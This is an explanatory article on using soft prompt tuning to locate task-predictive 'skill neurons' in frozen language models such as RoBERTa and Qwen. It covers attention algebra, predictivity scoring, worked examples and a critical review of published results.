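# Soft prompt tuning as a way to study task-specific neurons in frozen language models

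## What soft prompts and neurons are, and why they are studied together

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to words, either the next word of a text or a word that has been blanked out. The network converts text into lists of numbers to process it, but these lists don't have to represent words. A soft prompt is a short sequence of such lists that a researcher adds to the ordinary input and adjusts by training until the model performs a chosen task, such as telling favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. The model's parameters (its weights) do not change. Engineers took up the technique around 2021 as an inexpensive way to adapt large models. A smaller line of work uses soft prompts to study the models themselves. Researchers use a soft prompt to keep a model on one task, then look for the internal units, called neurons, whose behaviour tracks that task.

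### Tokens, layers and neurons

A tokenizer first splits a model's input into a sequence of tokens, each a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Every token in the vocabulary has an embedding, a vector of *d* numbers learned in pretraining, the model's initial training on large amounts of text (*d* is 768 in BERT-base, a much-studied early model). The input tokens' embeddings then pass through a stack of layers with the same structure. This architecture is called the transformer, and nearly all current language models use some version of it.

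Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network. Attention moves information between positions, so the vector at one position comes to depend on the vectors at others. The feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately, using the same weights at every position. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at a position into a probability for every word in the vocabulary.

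Models differ in which positions each token can attend to. Masked models such as BERT and RoBERTa learn to fill in a blank from the words on both sides of it. Left-to-right models such as GPT-2 and Llama learn to predict the next token, and each position depends only on itself and earlier positions.

The neurons in question sit in the feed-forward network, which holds about two thirds of a layer's parameters. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, write it as

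FFN(x) = f(xKᵀ + b₁)V + b₂

Here x is the vector at one position, K and V are weight matrices with one row per neuron and *d* columns, b₁ and b₂ are learned constants, and f is a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The activation of neuron *i* is a single number, aᵢ. The network computes it by multiplying x entry by entry with row *i* of K, adding up the products, adding the neuron's constant from b₁ and applying f. It then multiplies row *i* of V by aᵢ and adds the result to the output.

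In a toy case with *d* = 2, x is (1, 2), the neuron's row of K is (3, −1), and its constant is zero, so its activation is 3 − 2 = 1. If its row of V is (0, 5), the neuron adds (0, 5) to the output. A neuron with an activation of zero adds nothing.

A neuron is one row of K (its incoming weights) together with the matching row of V (its outgoing weights). Its activation varies with the input and the position. Some other researchers use "neuron" to mean one entry of the vector x instead. Wang and colleagues defined neurons by their weights because they wanted to know where in the model's parameters a skill is located.

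Newer models use a gated version. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Auxiliary Metrics Help Decoding Skill Neurons in the Wild*, give the form in Llama as

FFN(h) = W₃((W₁h) ⊙ SiLU(W₂h))

where h plays the part of x, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), a smooth function that stays near zero when z is very negative and near z when z is large. Neuron *i* now has two incoming rows, one in W₁ and one in W₂, and an outgoing column in W₃. Its activation is the product of two numbers: row *i* of W₁ times h, and SiLU of row *i* of W₂ times h. One consequence is easy to miss. If f cuts off negative numbers, the older formula gives activations of zero or more, so a low activation means an idle neuron. A gated neuron can have a strongly negative activation and contribute a great deal.

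### Hard prompts, label words and soft prompts

A prompt is something added to the input to get a model to perform a task. To classify a film review with a masked model, one can add a blank to the review and compare the probabilities of a few chosen words, called label words, in that blank. Wang and colleagues use "Positive" and "Negative" and take the more probable word as the model's answer. This method uses the word prediction the model learned in pretraining, so it doesn't need a new classifier.

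A hard prompt consists of ordinary vocabulary tokens. A person usually writes it, but a program can also search for one, and the prompts found this way may be baffling. *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (Zhong, Friedman and Chen, 2021) shows one for a person's country of citizenship that contains the words "badminton pieces internationally representing".

The vectors in a soft prompt don't have to correspond to words. Qin and Eisner (2021), in *Learning How to Ask*, illustrate the advantage with the prompt "performed until his death in", followed by a blank for the year. The prompt suits the singer Cab Calloway, but "performed" and "his" are wrong for the painter Mary Cassatt. A person could rewrite the sentence, but vectors allow finer changes. The vectors for "performed" and "his" can be shifted slightly to make them less specific about occupation and gender, or a vector can be lengthened to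 give its word more emphasis.

Prompt tuning trains these vectors by gradient descent on examples of the task while the model stays frozen. The result is a tuned prompt, and the places it occupies in the sequence are the prompt positions. These can come before the text in a masked model, but Zhao and colleagues put them after the text in a left-to-right model. This kind of study requires that order because a left-to-right model processes vectors that come before the text without using the text, so their activations would be the same whatever the text was.

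### The trouble with plain text, fine-tuning and probes

It is hard to find which neurons of a pretrained model take part in judging sentiment just by running film reviews through it and recording the activations. Given a bare review, the model only predicts words, which doesn't require it to judge the film. A review also has many tokens, and each neuron has an activation at every one, so a researcher has to combine them into one value per neuron. Wang and colleagues tried two earlier methods, taking the average or the maximum over the tokens of the text, and found hardly any neurons that predicted the label well.

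Fine-tuning (further training of the model's weights on the task) makes the model give verdicts, but it also changes the model being studied. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) compares two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-3B, with their instruction-tuned versions. Only 8.5% to 29% of the 200 neurons identified per task were the same before and after instruction tuning. Fine-tuning on one dataset of reviews is a lighter intervention and may well change the model less. Still, a neuron found in a fine-tuned model is weak evidence about the original model.

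The third option is a probe, a separate classifier trained on the model's internal vectors. A probe might take the vectors for "a day" in some sentence and learn to output the label "date". Success is taken as evidence that the information was available in the vectors. But the probe has its own parameters and may simply learn the task, a well-known problem that Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) discuss in *Probing via Prompting*. They reset GPT-2's weights to random values, which removes everything it had learned, and trained probes on the reset model's vectors. A small neural-network probe still got 47.9% of part-of-speech labels right, compared with 12.6% for always guessing the most common label.

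Their alternative was a trained prefix, which is similar to a soft prompt. It scored 13.1% on the random network and 94.3% on the real GPT-2, slightly above the probe's 94.0%. These results favor prompting, but the prefix has trainable parameters, like the probe, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it can learn part of a task from the training data.

Probes have a second limitation, which controlling their size would not remove. They measure what can be read from the activations without testing whether it affects the model's output, so a probe could find information about sentiment that the model never uses.

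A tuned prompt avoids most of these problems. It leaves the pretrained weights unchanged, and the model itself outputs the judgment of the film. The prompt positions are also the same for every review, so each neuron's activations at those positions can be compared across reviews without averaging over tokens.

### From factual queries to neurons

Soft prompt tuning grew partly out of attempts to measure what language models had memorised. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) turned facts into sentences with a blank, such as "Dante was born in ___", and checked how highly the model ranked the right word. They wrote one template by hand for most kinds of fact. Since another wording sometimes worked better, they treated their scores as a lower bound on what the model had stored.

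In 2021 two groups tried to raise that bound by tuning vectors. Qin and Eisner started from the hand-written templates and raised the share of Wikidata facts that BERT-large completed correctly at the first guess from 28.9% to 51.1%. Zhong and colleagues, using the smaller BERT-base, went from 31.1% to 48.6%. Hand-written prompts still did better on the relation between countries and their capitals, with 68.0% against 59.6% for tuned prompts. Control runs by Zhong and colleagues also showed that part of the gain came from tuned prompts exploiting regularities in the training facts rather than from recall.

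Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, also used soft prompts, but to avoid storing and serving a separate model for each task. Fine-tuning a large model for ten tasks produces ten large models, whereas one frozen model can work with ten small prompts. They tested this on T5, a model that reads its input with one stack of layers (the encoder) and writes its output with another (the decoder). Prompt tuning performed worse than full fine-tuning at small sizes and matched it once models passed billions of parameters. More recently, *Robust Soft Skill Adaptation via Behavioral Localization in Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes training a short soft prompt to replace a written skill, a piece of text shared by a family of tasks, in a frozen agent.

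In *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2021) extended this work to neurons because they wanted to predict when a prompt tuned for one task would work on another. They gave the model a tuned prompt with no sentence attached and recorded which feed-forward neurons had a positive activation at the position where the answer would appear. Then they compared these sets of neurons across prompts.

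In RoBERTa-large, prompts tuned for the same task from different random starting points (seeds) had an average overlap score of 39.4%, compared with 21.4% for prompts tuned for different tasks. In T5-XXL, which has 11 billion parameters, the scores were 62.0% and 46.1%. The overlap also tracked transfer between tasks better than any measure of distance between the prompt vectors, which suggested that the activity a prompt causes inside the model matters more than where its vectors lie. But the measurement used no input sentence, so it could not show whether any given neuron behaves differently for a good review and a bad one.

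Wang and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, put the sentence back and read activations at the prompt positions. They found individual neurons whose activation there predicted the label, and named them skill neurons. They tested seven classification tasks on one model, RoBERTa-base, which has 110 million parameters. Ackermann and Ohmer (2023), in *On the Relationship between Skill Neurons and Robustness in Prompt Tuning*, repeated the search in RoBERTa-base and extended it to the encoder of T5-base. Zhao and colleagues extended it to a gated left-to-right model, Qwen 1.5 with 1.8 billion parameters.

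### The method on one film review

All these searches share a core method, which is easiest to follow on a single input. In this example, the input is the sentence "a warm and very funny film" and the model is RoBERTa-base, which Wang and colleagues used in their experiments on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labeled positive or negative.

The researcher first places 127 randomly chosen vectors between the blank and the sentence, then tunes them on many labelled reviews until the model tends to give "Positive" the higher probability in the blank for sentences like this one. Wang and colleagues did this five times with different random seeds, and the frozen model with its tuned prompt reached an average accuracy of 91.8%.

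The researcher then runs the sentence through the model with the tuned prompt in place and records the activation of every neuron at each of the 127 prompt positions. Attention carries information from the sentence to those positions, so the activations differ from review to review.

The next step is to score each neuron. Suppose a neuron's average activation at a certain prompt position is 0.2 over the training reviews, and for this sentence it is 0.9. Above-average activation counts as a prediction of "positive", which is correct here. The neuron's predictivity at that position is the share of correct predictions over reviews held back from training. A neuron that is reliably wrong also ranks high, because its predictions can be reversed. On SST-2 the best single neuron reached 91.6%, nearly the same as the whole model.

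So far, that number is evidence only that the label can be predicted from the neuron's activation, which was the complaint against probes. The last step is therefore to test whether the model relies on the top-ranked neurons. The researcher adds random noise to their activations and checks whether the model still favours "Positive" for the funny film, then does the same to an equal number of randomly chosen neurons for comparison. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, accuracy fell much further when the noise was added to the top-ranked neurons. Zhao and colleagues did not run this test with Qwen. They report correlations and leave causation to later work.

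## How a tuned prompt steers a frozen model

Prompt tuning uses much the same training loop as ordinary neural network training, but it updates only vectors that are part of the input. These tuned vectors then affect the rest of the sequence through attention.

### Training the vectors

In the film-review setup of Wang and colleagues, the 127 prompt vectors start as random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.03, and the first layer receives a single sequence: blank, prompt, review. Training tries to raise the probability of the correct label word in the blank, which is the same as lowering the loss

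L = −log p(y | blank, p₁, …, p₁₂₇, x)

where x is the review, y is the correct label word and p₁ to p₁₂₇ are the prompt vectors. If the model gives "Positive" a probability of 0.2 for a favourable review, the loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. At a probability of 0.9 it is only 0.11.

Backpropagation then works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each number of each prompt vector. It does this by going backwards from the output through every layer, and the frozen weights enter the calculation at each step. The weights therefore shape the direction in which the prompt moves, although they don't move themselves. In its simplest form the update is

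pₖ ← pₖ − η · ∂L/∂pₖ

where η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. Wang and colleagues used Adam, a common refinement of this rule, with a learning rate of 0.001 and eight reviews per step. Every 2,000 steps they measured accuracy on held-back reviews, and they stopped once it had failed to rise six times.

A left-to-right model may have to produce an answer of several tokens, so its loss covers all of them. Zhao and colleagues minimise

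L = −E[ (1/|y|) Σⱼ log p(yⱼ | x, p₁, …, pₗ, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁) ]

Here x is the instruction, *l* is the number of prompt vectors, |y| is the number of tokens in the desired answer, and E is the average over training examples. The model predicts each answer token from the instruction, the prompt vectors and the earlier tokens of the desired answer. For a two-token answer with probabilities 0.5 and 0.8, the loss is (0.69 + 0.22)/2, or about 0.46. Dividing by |y| keeps long answers from counting more than short ones.

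These prompts are tiny compared with the models. RoBERTa-base has a width of 768, so 127 vectors contain 127 × 768 = 97,536 trainable numbers, about 0.09% of the model's 110 million parameters. Ackermann and Ohmer used 100 vectors of the same width, or 76,800 numbers. Zhao and colleagues trained 20 vectors in the 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5. Models of that size usually have a width of around 2,000, so the prompt would contain roughly 40,000 numbers, or 0.002% of the model's parameters.

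### Inside one attention head

An attention layer contains several heads, which work side by side with separate weights. Each head multiplies the vector at a position by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To compute the output at position *i*, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key at each position *j*, scales it and exponentiates it. Call the resulting positive number eᵢⱼ. Dividing by the total gives the attention weights, and the output is the weighted sum of the values:

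Aᵢⱼ = eᵢⱼ / Σᵣ eᵢᵣ

tᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Now add one prompt vector at position 0. The head computes a key and a value for it with the same frozen matrices. The sum in the denominator gains one term, eᵢ₀, and the prompt receives a share *a* of the attention, where a = eᵢ₀ / (eᵢ₀ + Σᵣ eᵢᵣ) and the sum runs over the original tokens. The numerators for those tokens are the same as before, so each of their weights shrinks by the same factor:

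A′ᵢⱼ = (1 − a) Aᵢⱼ

t′ᵢ = (1 − a) tᵢ + a v₀

The new output is a mixture of the old output and the prompt's value vector. *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2021) derives this for any number of added vectors, where *a* is the total attention those vectors receive and v₀ is a weighted average of their values.

Suppose at some position in the film review, the numbers eᵢⱼ for "funny", "warm" and "film" are 6, 3 and 1, so the attention weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the three values are (2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 4), the output is (1.2, 1.0). A prompt vector with eᵢ₀ = 2.5 raises the total from 10 to 12.5 and receives a = 0.2 of the attention. The other weights drop to 0.48, 0.24 and 0.08. With a prompt value of (5, 0), the new output is 0.8 × (1.2, 1.0) + 0.2 × (5, 0) = (1.96, 0.8).

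Adding the prompt leaves "funny" with twice the attention of "warm". No prompt vector can change that ratio, because the prompt only adds to a denominator that both words share. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) bases a theory of what prompts can and cannot do on this limit, and confirms it in the first layer of LLaMA, where a trained prefix left the relative attention among the input tokens unchanged.

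The text influences the size of *a*, since the query at position *i* comes from the text. With several prompt vectors, it could also influence the direction of the shift by spreading attention over them differently for different inputs. In practice, Petrov and colleagues found that the distribution of attention across the prefix positions barely changed with the input. They guess that this is because each vector has to meet two conflicting requirements, since its key has to attract attention while its value has to point in the right direction.

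### From a shifted output to different neurons

The attention output enters the feed-forward network, where a shift in that output can switch neurons on or off. For example, a neuron might have (3, −1) as its row of K and −3 as its constant. This example ignores normalisation and the vector that the model carries over from before the attention step. Without the prompt, the neuron computes 3.6 − 1.0 − 3 = −0.4, which becomes zero if f cuts off negative numbers. With the prompt, it computes 5.88 − 0.8 − 3 = 2.08. The neuron's weights are the same, but it now adds its row of V to the output.

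The next attention layer receives these altered vectors, so the fixed ratios no longer protect its pattern. Petrov and colleagues work this out for two attention layers with nothing in between. Write s(u, w) for the score a second-layer head computes from the vectors u and w at two positions, before exponentiating. The vector at position *i* is now (1 − aᵢ)tᵢ + aᵢv₀, and multiplying out gives

s′ᵢⱼ = (1 − aᵢ)(1 − aⱼ) s(tᵢ, tⱼ) + aᵢ(1 − aⱼ) s(v₀, tⱼ) + (1 − aᵢ)aⱼ s(tᵢ, v₀) + aᵢaⱼ s(v₀, v₀)

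The second term can differ from one token *j* to another, which is enough to change their relative attention. Suppose "funny" and "film" originally had equal scores, every position gives the prompt 0.2 of its attention, and s(v₀, tⱼ) is 5 for "funny" and 0 for "film". The score for "funny" is then higher by 0.2 × 0.8 × 5 = 0.8. Since e^0.8 is about 2.2, "funny" receives 2.2 times as much attention as "film".

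Fine-tuning can still do more, because it can change the function s itself and so make the model match pairs of tokens in a new way. In this simplified model, the prompt rescales the existing match between tᵢ and tⱼ and adds terms that each depend on one of the two tokens. Feed-forward networks between the layers make the real effects more complicated, and the formula doesn't determine how much more a prompt can achieve through them.

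### Prefix tuning adds vectors at every layer

Much of the theory concerns prefix tuning, a close relative of prompt tuning. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) introduced this method, which adds trainable keys and values to the attention at every layer. Prompt tuning adds vectors only to the input embeddings, and the deeper layers compute everything else. With 127 positions in each of the 12 layers of RoBERTa-base, prefix tuning would train 2 × 12 × 127 × 768 numbers, about 2.3 million, or 24 times as many as the soft prompt of Wang and colleagues.

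The extra freedom helps, since performance on text generation fell significantly when *Prefix-Tuning* restricted training to the embedding layer. Prefix tuning can also set keys and values separately, but *Revisiting Prefix-tuning* (2024) found that a structure shared between them is crucial to good performance. The usual training recipe creates this structure by generating the prefix vectors from other parameters instead of training them directly. The importance of sharing is in tension with the guess that prompts are held back because each vector must supply both a key and a value.

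Prefix tuning has a more basic drawback for studying neurons. A prefix position consists only of keys and values for other positions to attend to. It produces no output to pass through the feed-forward network, so no neuron has an activation there to record. A soft prompt vector goes through every layer like an ordinary token, so every feed-forward neuron has an activation at its position. Li and colleagues could use a prefix for their comparison with probes because they only needed the model's answers.

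### Tasks that a prompt cannot reach

Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences of their derivation in transformers small enough to inspect. They trained a one-layer, one-head model to sort ten digits into ascending order, with 91% accuracy. Full fine-tuning then taught it to sort them into descending order with 85% accuracy, while prefix tuning scored 0% on the same task. The head had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and a prefix could not reverse that order.

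Results were very different when the model had already learned the task. The same researchers trained a one-layer, four-head model on a mixture of four tasks: sorting digits in ascending order, sorting them in descending order, adding one to each digit and adding two to each digit. The input didn't indicate which task to do, so the model got each one right about a quarter of the time. A prefix of a single vector raised accuracy on the chosen task to between 90% and 98%. Without a prefix, the attention output at the last input position was unrelated to the task the model then performed, but with one, the outputs formed a separate cluster for each task. Petrov and colleagues suggest that the model works on all four solutions in parallel and that the constant shift selects one of them.

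Making the model deeper did not remove the limit in their experiments. With a 12-vector prefix, a 40-layer model pretrained on the same four tasks learned to sort and then add one with 93% accuracy, but it reached only 1% on replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs, a counting task. In a shallower model, LoRA, which trains a small correction to the weights, reached 92% on the counting task, while a 12-vector prefix with the same number of trainable parameters scored 0%. These are toy models, and the researchers leave open how far the limits apply to large pretrained ones.

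In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) reach a compatible view from probability theory. They treat a pretrained network as a predictor that has learned a range of tasks and uses its context to infer which one applies. An optimal prompt supplies the evidence that narrows this range. Some target tasks can't be reached this way and require changing the weights.

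Other theoretical results seem to point the other way. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023, a different group from the one that named skill neurons) proves that there is a transformer that can approximate any function in a very broad class when only its prompt is changed. The proof relies on choosing the transformer's weights. For a single given layer, the same paper constructs datasets that the layer cannot memorise with a prompt of any length. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) also objects that later universality theorems rely on weights that training is not guaranteed to find, or even come close to.

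In *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) calculate that one of these constructions needs a prompt longer than 10 to the power 10⁶⁴⁰ to memorise two short input–output pairs, which shows how far it is from practice. They also prove that, for any transformer, whatever its weights, the number of pairs a prompt can make it reliably memorise grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length. This result is more relevant to a pretrained model, whose weights were not chosen to suit a proof.

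*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) challenges this more directly, reporting that prefix tuning does alter attention patterns in large language models, and alters them more as the prefix grows. The two findings can both be true, because the fixed ratios apply within one layer given the same inputs. Deeper layers receive inputs that have already changed, and any attention that moves to the prefix also changes the overall pattern. However, the prefix-tuned models performed badly despite large changes in attention, so an inability to change attention is unlikely to be the main reason for their poor results.

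### Where the prompt stands decides what can be measured

The fixed ratios describe attention from the input tokens. Skill-neuron studies instead record activations at the prompt positions, where the query comes from the prompt vector itself. Training can therefore change which words of the review a prompt position attends to, even in the first layer. This helps explain why information about the label collects at those positions. Because a prompt position attends to the review, its vector is no longer constant by the second layer. The vector already contains some information about the review, as do the key and value that other positions receive from it.

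This requires the prompt position to have access to the text, so in a left-to-right model the prompt must come after the text. A prompt at the start could still steer the answer, since later tokens attend to it, but a neuron's activation at the prompt position would be the same for every review. Its correlation with the label would then be undefined, because computing it means dividing by the standard deviation of the activations, which would be zero.

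Zhao and colleagues place the prompt after the instruction, so the instruction's tokens cannot attend to it and the model processes them as it would without a prompt. The prompt affects the computation only at its own positions and in the answer that follows. In the loss given above, the model predicts the first answer token from its output at the last prompt position, so neurons recorded there are part of the computation that produces the answer.

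Petrov and colleagues note that their results don't necessarily hold for a soft prompt placed after the input, because its vectors in deeper layers depend on the text. They leave open whether such a prompt is more powerful than one placed before the input. The same reasoning applies to a prompt in a masked model. These are the two setups in which prompt positions carry usable activations, and in both, the "constant shift" description is exact only for the prompt's effect on input tokens in the first layer. In Zhao's setup, those tokens receive no shift at all.

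In T5, the prompt is part of the encoder's input, which the encoder processes in both directions. The decoder has no prompt positions, so Ackermann and Ohmer could score neurons only in the encoder. On some tasks, the best neuron they found predicted the label less accurately than the full model did. They suspect that the decoder contains more predictive neurons.

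## Scoring neurons by how well they predict the task label

RoBERTa-base has 3,072 neurons in each of its 12 layers, or 36,864 in total. With a tuned prompt of 127 vectors, each neuron has 127 activations per input that a researcher could compare with the label. Wang and colleagues reduce these to a single predictivity score for each neuron and rank the neurons by that score.

### From activations to a ranking

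Take a task with two labels, y = 1 for a positive review and y = 0 for a negative one, and three separate sets of examples for training, development and testing. Write a(N, p, x) for the activation of neuron N at prompt position p when the input is x. Averaging over the T training examples gives the neuron's baseline at that position:

b(N, p) = (1/T) Σₓ a(N, p, x)

On the n development examples, an activation above the baseline counts as a prediction of label 1, and any other activation as a prediction of label 0. Call this prediction ŷ. The accuracy at that position is the share of correct predictions:

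Acc(N, p) = (1/n) Σₓ 1[ŷ = y]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Since a reliably wrong neuron is as informative as a reliably right one, the score uses whichever direction works better:

Pred(N, p) = max(Acc(N, p), 1 − Acc(N, p))

Wang and colleagues compare this step to the role of inhibitory neurons in brains. It also means that no neuron can score below 0.5.

Two more steps produce a single number. Within each tuned prompt, the neuron keeps the score from its best position. The final predictivity is the average of these best scores over five prompts P₁ to P₅, tuned from different seeds:

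Pred(N) = (1/5) Σₖ max Pred(N, p), with the maximum over positions p in Pₖ

The best position can differ from prompt to prompt, which is reasonable because every vector starts from random numbers and a position in one prompt has no particular relation to the same position in another. The direction can differ too, since the formula picks it before averaging, so a neuron could score well even if its activation is high for positive reviews under one prompt and low for them under another.

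Because the baseline is a mean, it can be a poor threshold. Suppose 50 negative reviews all give an activation of 0.1, 45 positive ones give 0.2 and the remaining 5 positive ones give 3. The mean is 0.29. Only the last 5 reviews are above it, so the neuron classifies 55% of the reviews correctly, although a threshold of 0.15 would classify them all correctly. The advantage of the baseline is that it requires no labels, which are used only to choose the direction, position and neuron.

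Skill neurons are the highest-ranked neurons, but the definition doesn't set a cutoff. Wang and colleagues keep the top 2% of neurons in one experiment and the top 20% in another, while Ackermann and Ohmer never choose a fixed set. Every model has a top 2% on every task, so a neuron can be called a skill neuron without having a high score.

The formula in the paper takes the maximum over prompt positions, but the documentation for the published code, *Skill Neuron*, lists the mean and the minimum as options for selecting neurons. Anyone repeating the work should also check how their code combines the positions.

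### Two neurons and six reviews

In this toy case, the development set has six reviews. At one position of a tuned prompt, neuron A has a baseline of 0.5 and neuron B has a baseline of 0.3.

| Review | Label | Activation of A | Activation of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | positive | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | positive | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| 3 | positive | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 4 | negative | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 5 | negative | 0.1 | 0.6 |
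| 6 | negative | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Neuron A's activation is above its baseline for reviews 1 and 2 and below it for the rest. It predicts every label correctly except review 3's, so its accuracy is 5/6 and its predictivity at this position is 0.83. Neuron B predicts all six labels incorrectly, so its accuracy is 0. Reversing its predictions gives it a predictivity of 1.

Now suppose the prompt has a second position, where A gets 4 of the 6 right and B gets 3. Each neuron's score for the prompt is the better of its two results, 0.83 for A and 1 for B. With a second tuned prompt, A gets 5/6 at its best position, but B gets only 3/6 at both. A now ranks higher, with an average of 0.83 to B's 0.75, because B's perfect score under the first prompt did not hold under the second.

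### Tasks with three classes

A single threshold can only divide inputs into two groups, so a task with three labels needs at least two thresholds. MNLI, for example, asks whether one sentence follows from another (entailment), contradicts it or does neither (neutral). Wang and colleagues split it into two subtasks, entailment against contradiction and neutral against the other two labels. They score neurons separately on each subtask but keep the prompts they tuned on the full three-way task. To collect the top 100 skill neurons for MNLI, they take 50 different neurons from each subtask.

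*Skill Neuron* splits a set of tweets in the same way, into positive against negative and neutral against non-neutral. Its conversion script gives the two MNLI subtasks equal numbers of each label. The balance matters because a neuron that is below its threshold for every example scores 50% on a balanced set but 67% when two thirds of the examples have the same label.

To predict one of three labels, the researchers train a logistic regression on the activations of the best neuron from each of the two subtasks. This simple classifier computes a weighted sum of its inputs for each class and turns the sums into probabilities. On MNLI, a plot of the two activations shows three distinguishable clusters, one for each label. The regression is a very small probe with a few trained weights, so its accuracy on a three-class task measures something different from the predictivity of one neuron.

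### The best neurons beside the full model

Wang and colleagues used seven English datasets with RoBERTa-base, a small model from 2019. IMDB contains whole film reviews, while SST-2 contains single sentences. Tweet is the sentiment part of a larger collection of Twitter tasks. The task in QNLI is to decide whether a passage contains the answer to a question. The researchers used only business and sports from AG News's four topics, and only companies and athletes from DBpedia's fourteen.

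The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs, with the standard deviation.

| Task | Labels | Development examples | Full model with tuned prompt | Best neuron, or best two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2 | 13,470 | 91.8 ± 0.5 | 91.6 ± 0.3 |
| IMDB | 2 | 5,000 | 91.6 ± 0.5 | 92.0 ± 0.3 |
| QNLI | 2 | 20,949 | 85.7 ± 0.7 | 86.0 ± 0.4 |
| AG News | 2 | 12,034 | 98.8 ± 0.1 | 98.9 ± 0.1 |
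| DBpedia | 2 | 16,100 | 99.7 ± 0.1 | 99.8 ± 0.1 |
| MNLI | 3 | 78,541 | 76.8 ± 1.8 | 74.7 ± 2.5 |
| Tweet | 3 | 2,000 | 70.0 ± 0.2 | 56.0 ± 3.2 |

On the five two-label tasks, a single neuron out of 36,864 predicts the label about as accurately as the whole model. The differences of a few tenths of a point are too small to be meaningful. On SST-2's 872 test sentences, an accuracy of 92% has a standard error of about 0.9 points. The two topic tasks are also too easy to be very informative, since neurons found with untuned prompts scored nearly as high on them.

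Wang and colleagues write that for all the tasks they found skill neurons with performance comparable to prompt tuning. This is fair for MNLI, where two neurons come within about two points of the full model, but not for Tweet, where the gap is 14 points. The paper doesn't discuss this gap. When the researchers repeated the search in a randomly initialised network, they got 48.3% on Tweet in all five runs, which suggests that the regression always gave the most common answer. If so, the two best neurons in the trained model beat a constant answer by about 8 points, and the full model beats it by about 22. The label information for Tweet may be spread over more than two neurons, or the mean may be a bad threshold for this task.

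Ackermann and Ohmer calculated the same score on a partly different set of tasks, including paraphrase detection and ethical judgement. In RoBERTa-base, they again found only a few highly predictive neurons per dataset, mostly in the upper layers, and the best of these largely matched the model's accuracy. The best neurons in the encoder of T5-base did the same on some tasks. A second group has therefore reproduced the basic result, though it used prompt-tuning code and one prompt per dataset from researchers who include members of the first team.

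### Why the score uses prompt positions

When Wang and colleagues used averages or maxima over the ordinary input tokens instead, they found hardly any predictive neurons. The comparison is slightly uneven, because a neuron's score is the best of 127 attempts at the prompt positions but comes from only one attempt after averaging. But the best of 127 independent sets of random guesses on IMDB's 5,000 development reviews would typically be only about 52% accurate, so the extra attempts can't explain scores around 90%.

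It is less clear why the prompt helps so much, and Wang and colleagues leave the explanation to future work. Zhao and colleagues point out that activations are hard to combine when a feature spans many tokens. In "a warm and very funny film", a neuron might be active at "funny" and inactive at the other five words. Averaging dilutes that signal, and in a long review the maximum may come from an unrelated word. At a prompt position, attention has already combined information from across the text.

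Wang and colleagues suspect that prompt tuning is not the only way to locate these neurons, but they didn't test this. On SST-2, scores were much lower when they averaged over the prompt positions instead of taking the best one, and also when they counted only the neurons with high activations for positive reviews. This is a practical reason for the two maxima in the formula, but a maximum can never give a lower score than the alternatives it replaces, so higher scores alone don't make it the better measure.

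The researchers scored every neuron from a single set of recorded activations. They decided against the more direct approach of disabling each neuron in turn and measuring how much performance dropped, because it would have taken 36,864 separate runs over the data. *Neuron Empirical Gradient* (2024) later used a method between these two. It replaced activations with gradients, which measure how much the model's output changes when a neuron's activation changes, and trained classifiers on the gradients for a set of neurons.

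The choice of score can also reverse a conclusion about which neurons matter. In 2018, Morcos and colleagues had reported that units selective for one class were no more important to a network than other units. Their selectivity index compares the average activation for the favoured class, m₁, with the average for the remaining classes, m₂:

(m₁ − m₂) / (m₁ + m₂)

A neuron with average activations of 0.10 and 0.02 on the two classes has a selectivity index of 0.67, while one with averages of 1.0 and 0.8 has an index of only 0.11. But if the second neuron's activations hardly vary within each class, a threshold at 0.9 separates the classes perfectly. The first neuron might be at zero for most inputs of both classes, with a few large values producing its averages. Predictivity measures this overlap, which the index misses because it uses only the averages. When Wang and colleagues added noise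 to RoBERTa's neurons in order of the selectivity index, the damage was no greater than with randomly chosen neurons, as Morcos and colleagues would have expected. The damage was greater than with random neurons on all seven tasks when they added noise in order of predictivity.

### Keywords and label words

A neuron might predict sentiment by reacting to words like "terrible" rather than through a general skill for judging sentiment. To check this, Wang and colleagues took the top neuron for each task and listed the vocabulary words whose embeddings were most and least similar in direction to the neuron's weights. They also listed the words for which its average activation was highest and lowest. They conclude that for SST-2 these words do not convey sentiment.

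The lists don't support this very well. The least similar words for the SST-2 neuron include "sham", "bogus", "uneven" and "unnatural", and the words with the lowest activation include "repression", "illegal", "abusers" and "refuse". Many readers would call these negative. The words with the highest activation include "village", "mafia" and "tired", which aren't clearly positive. The neurons are clearly not clean keyword detectors, but the evidence doesn't rule out a neuron that is partly sensitive to negative words, because it consists of short lists for one neuron per task, with no measure of how much sentiment a random list would contain.

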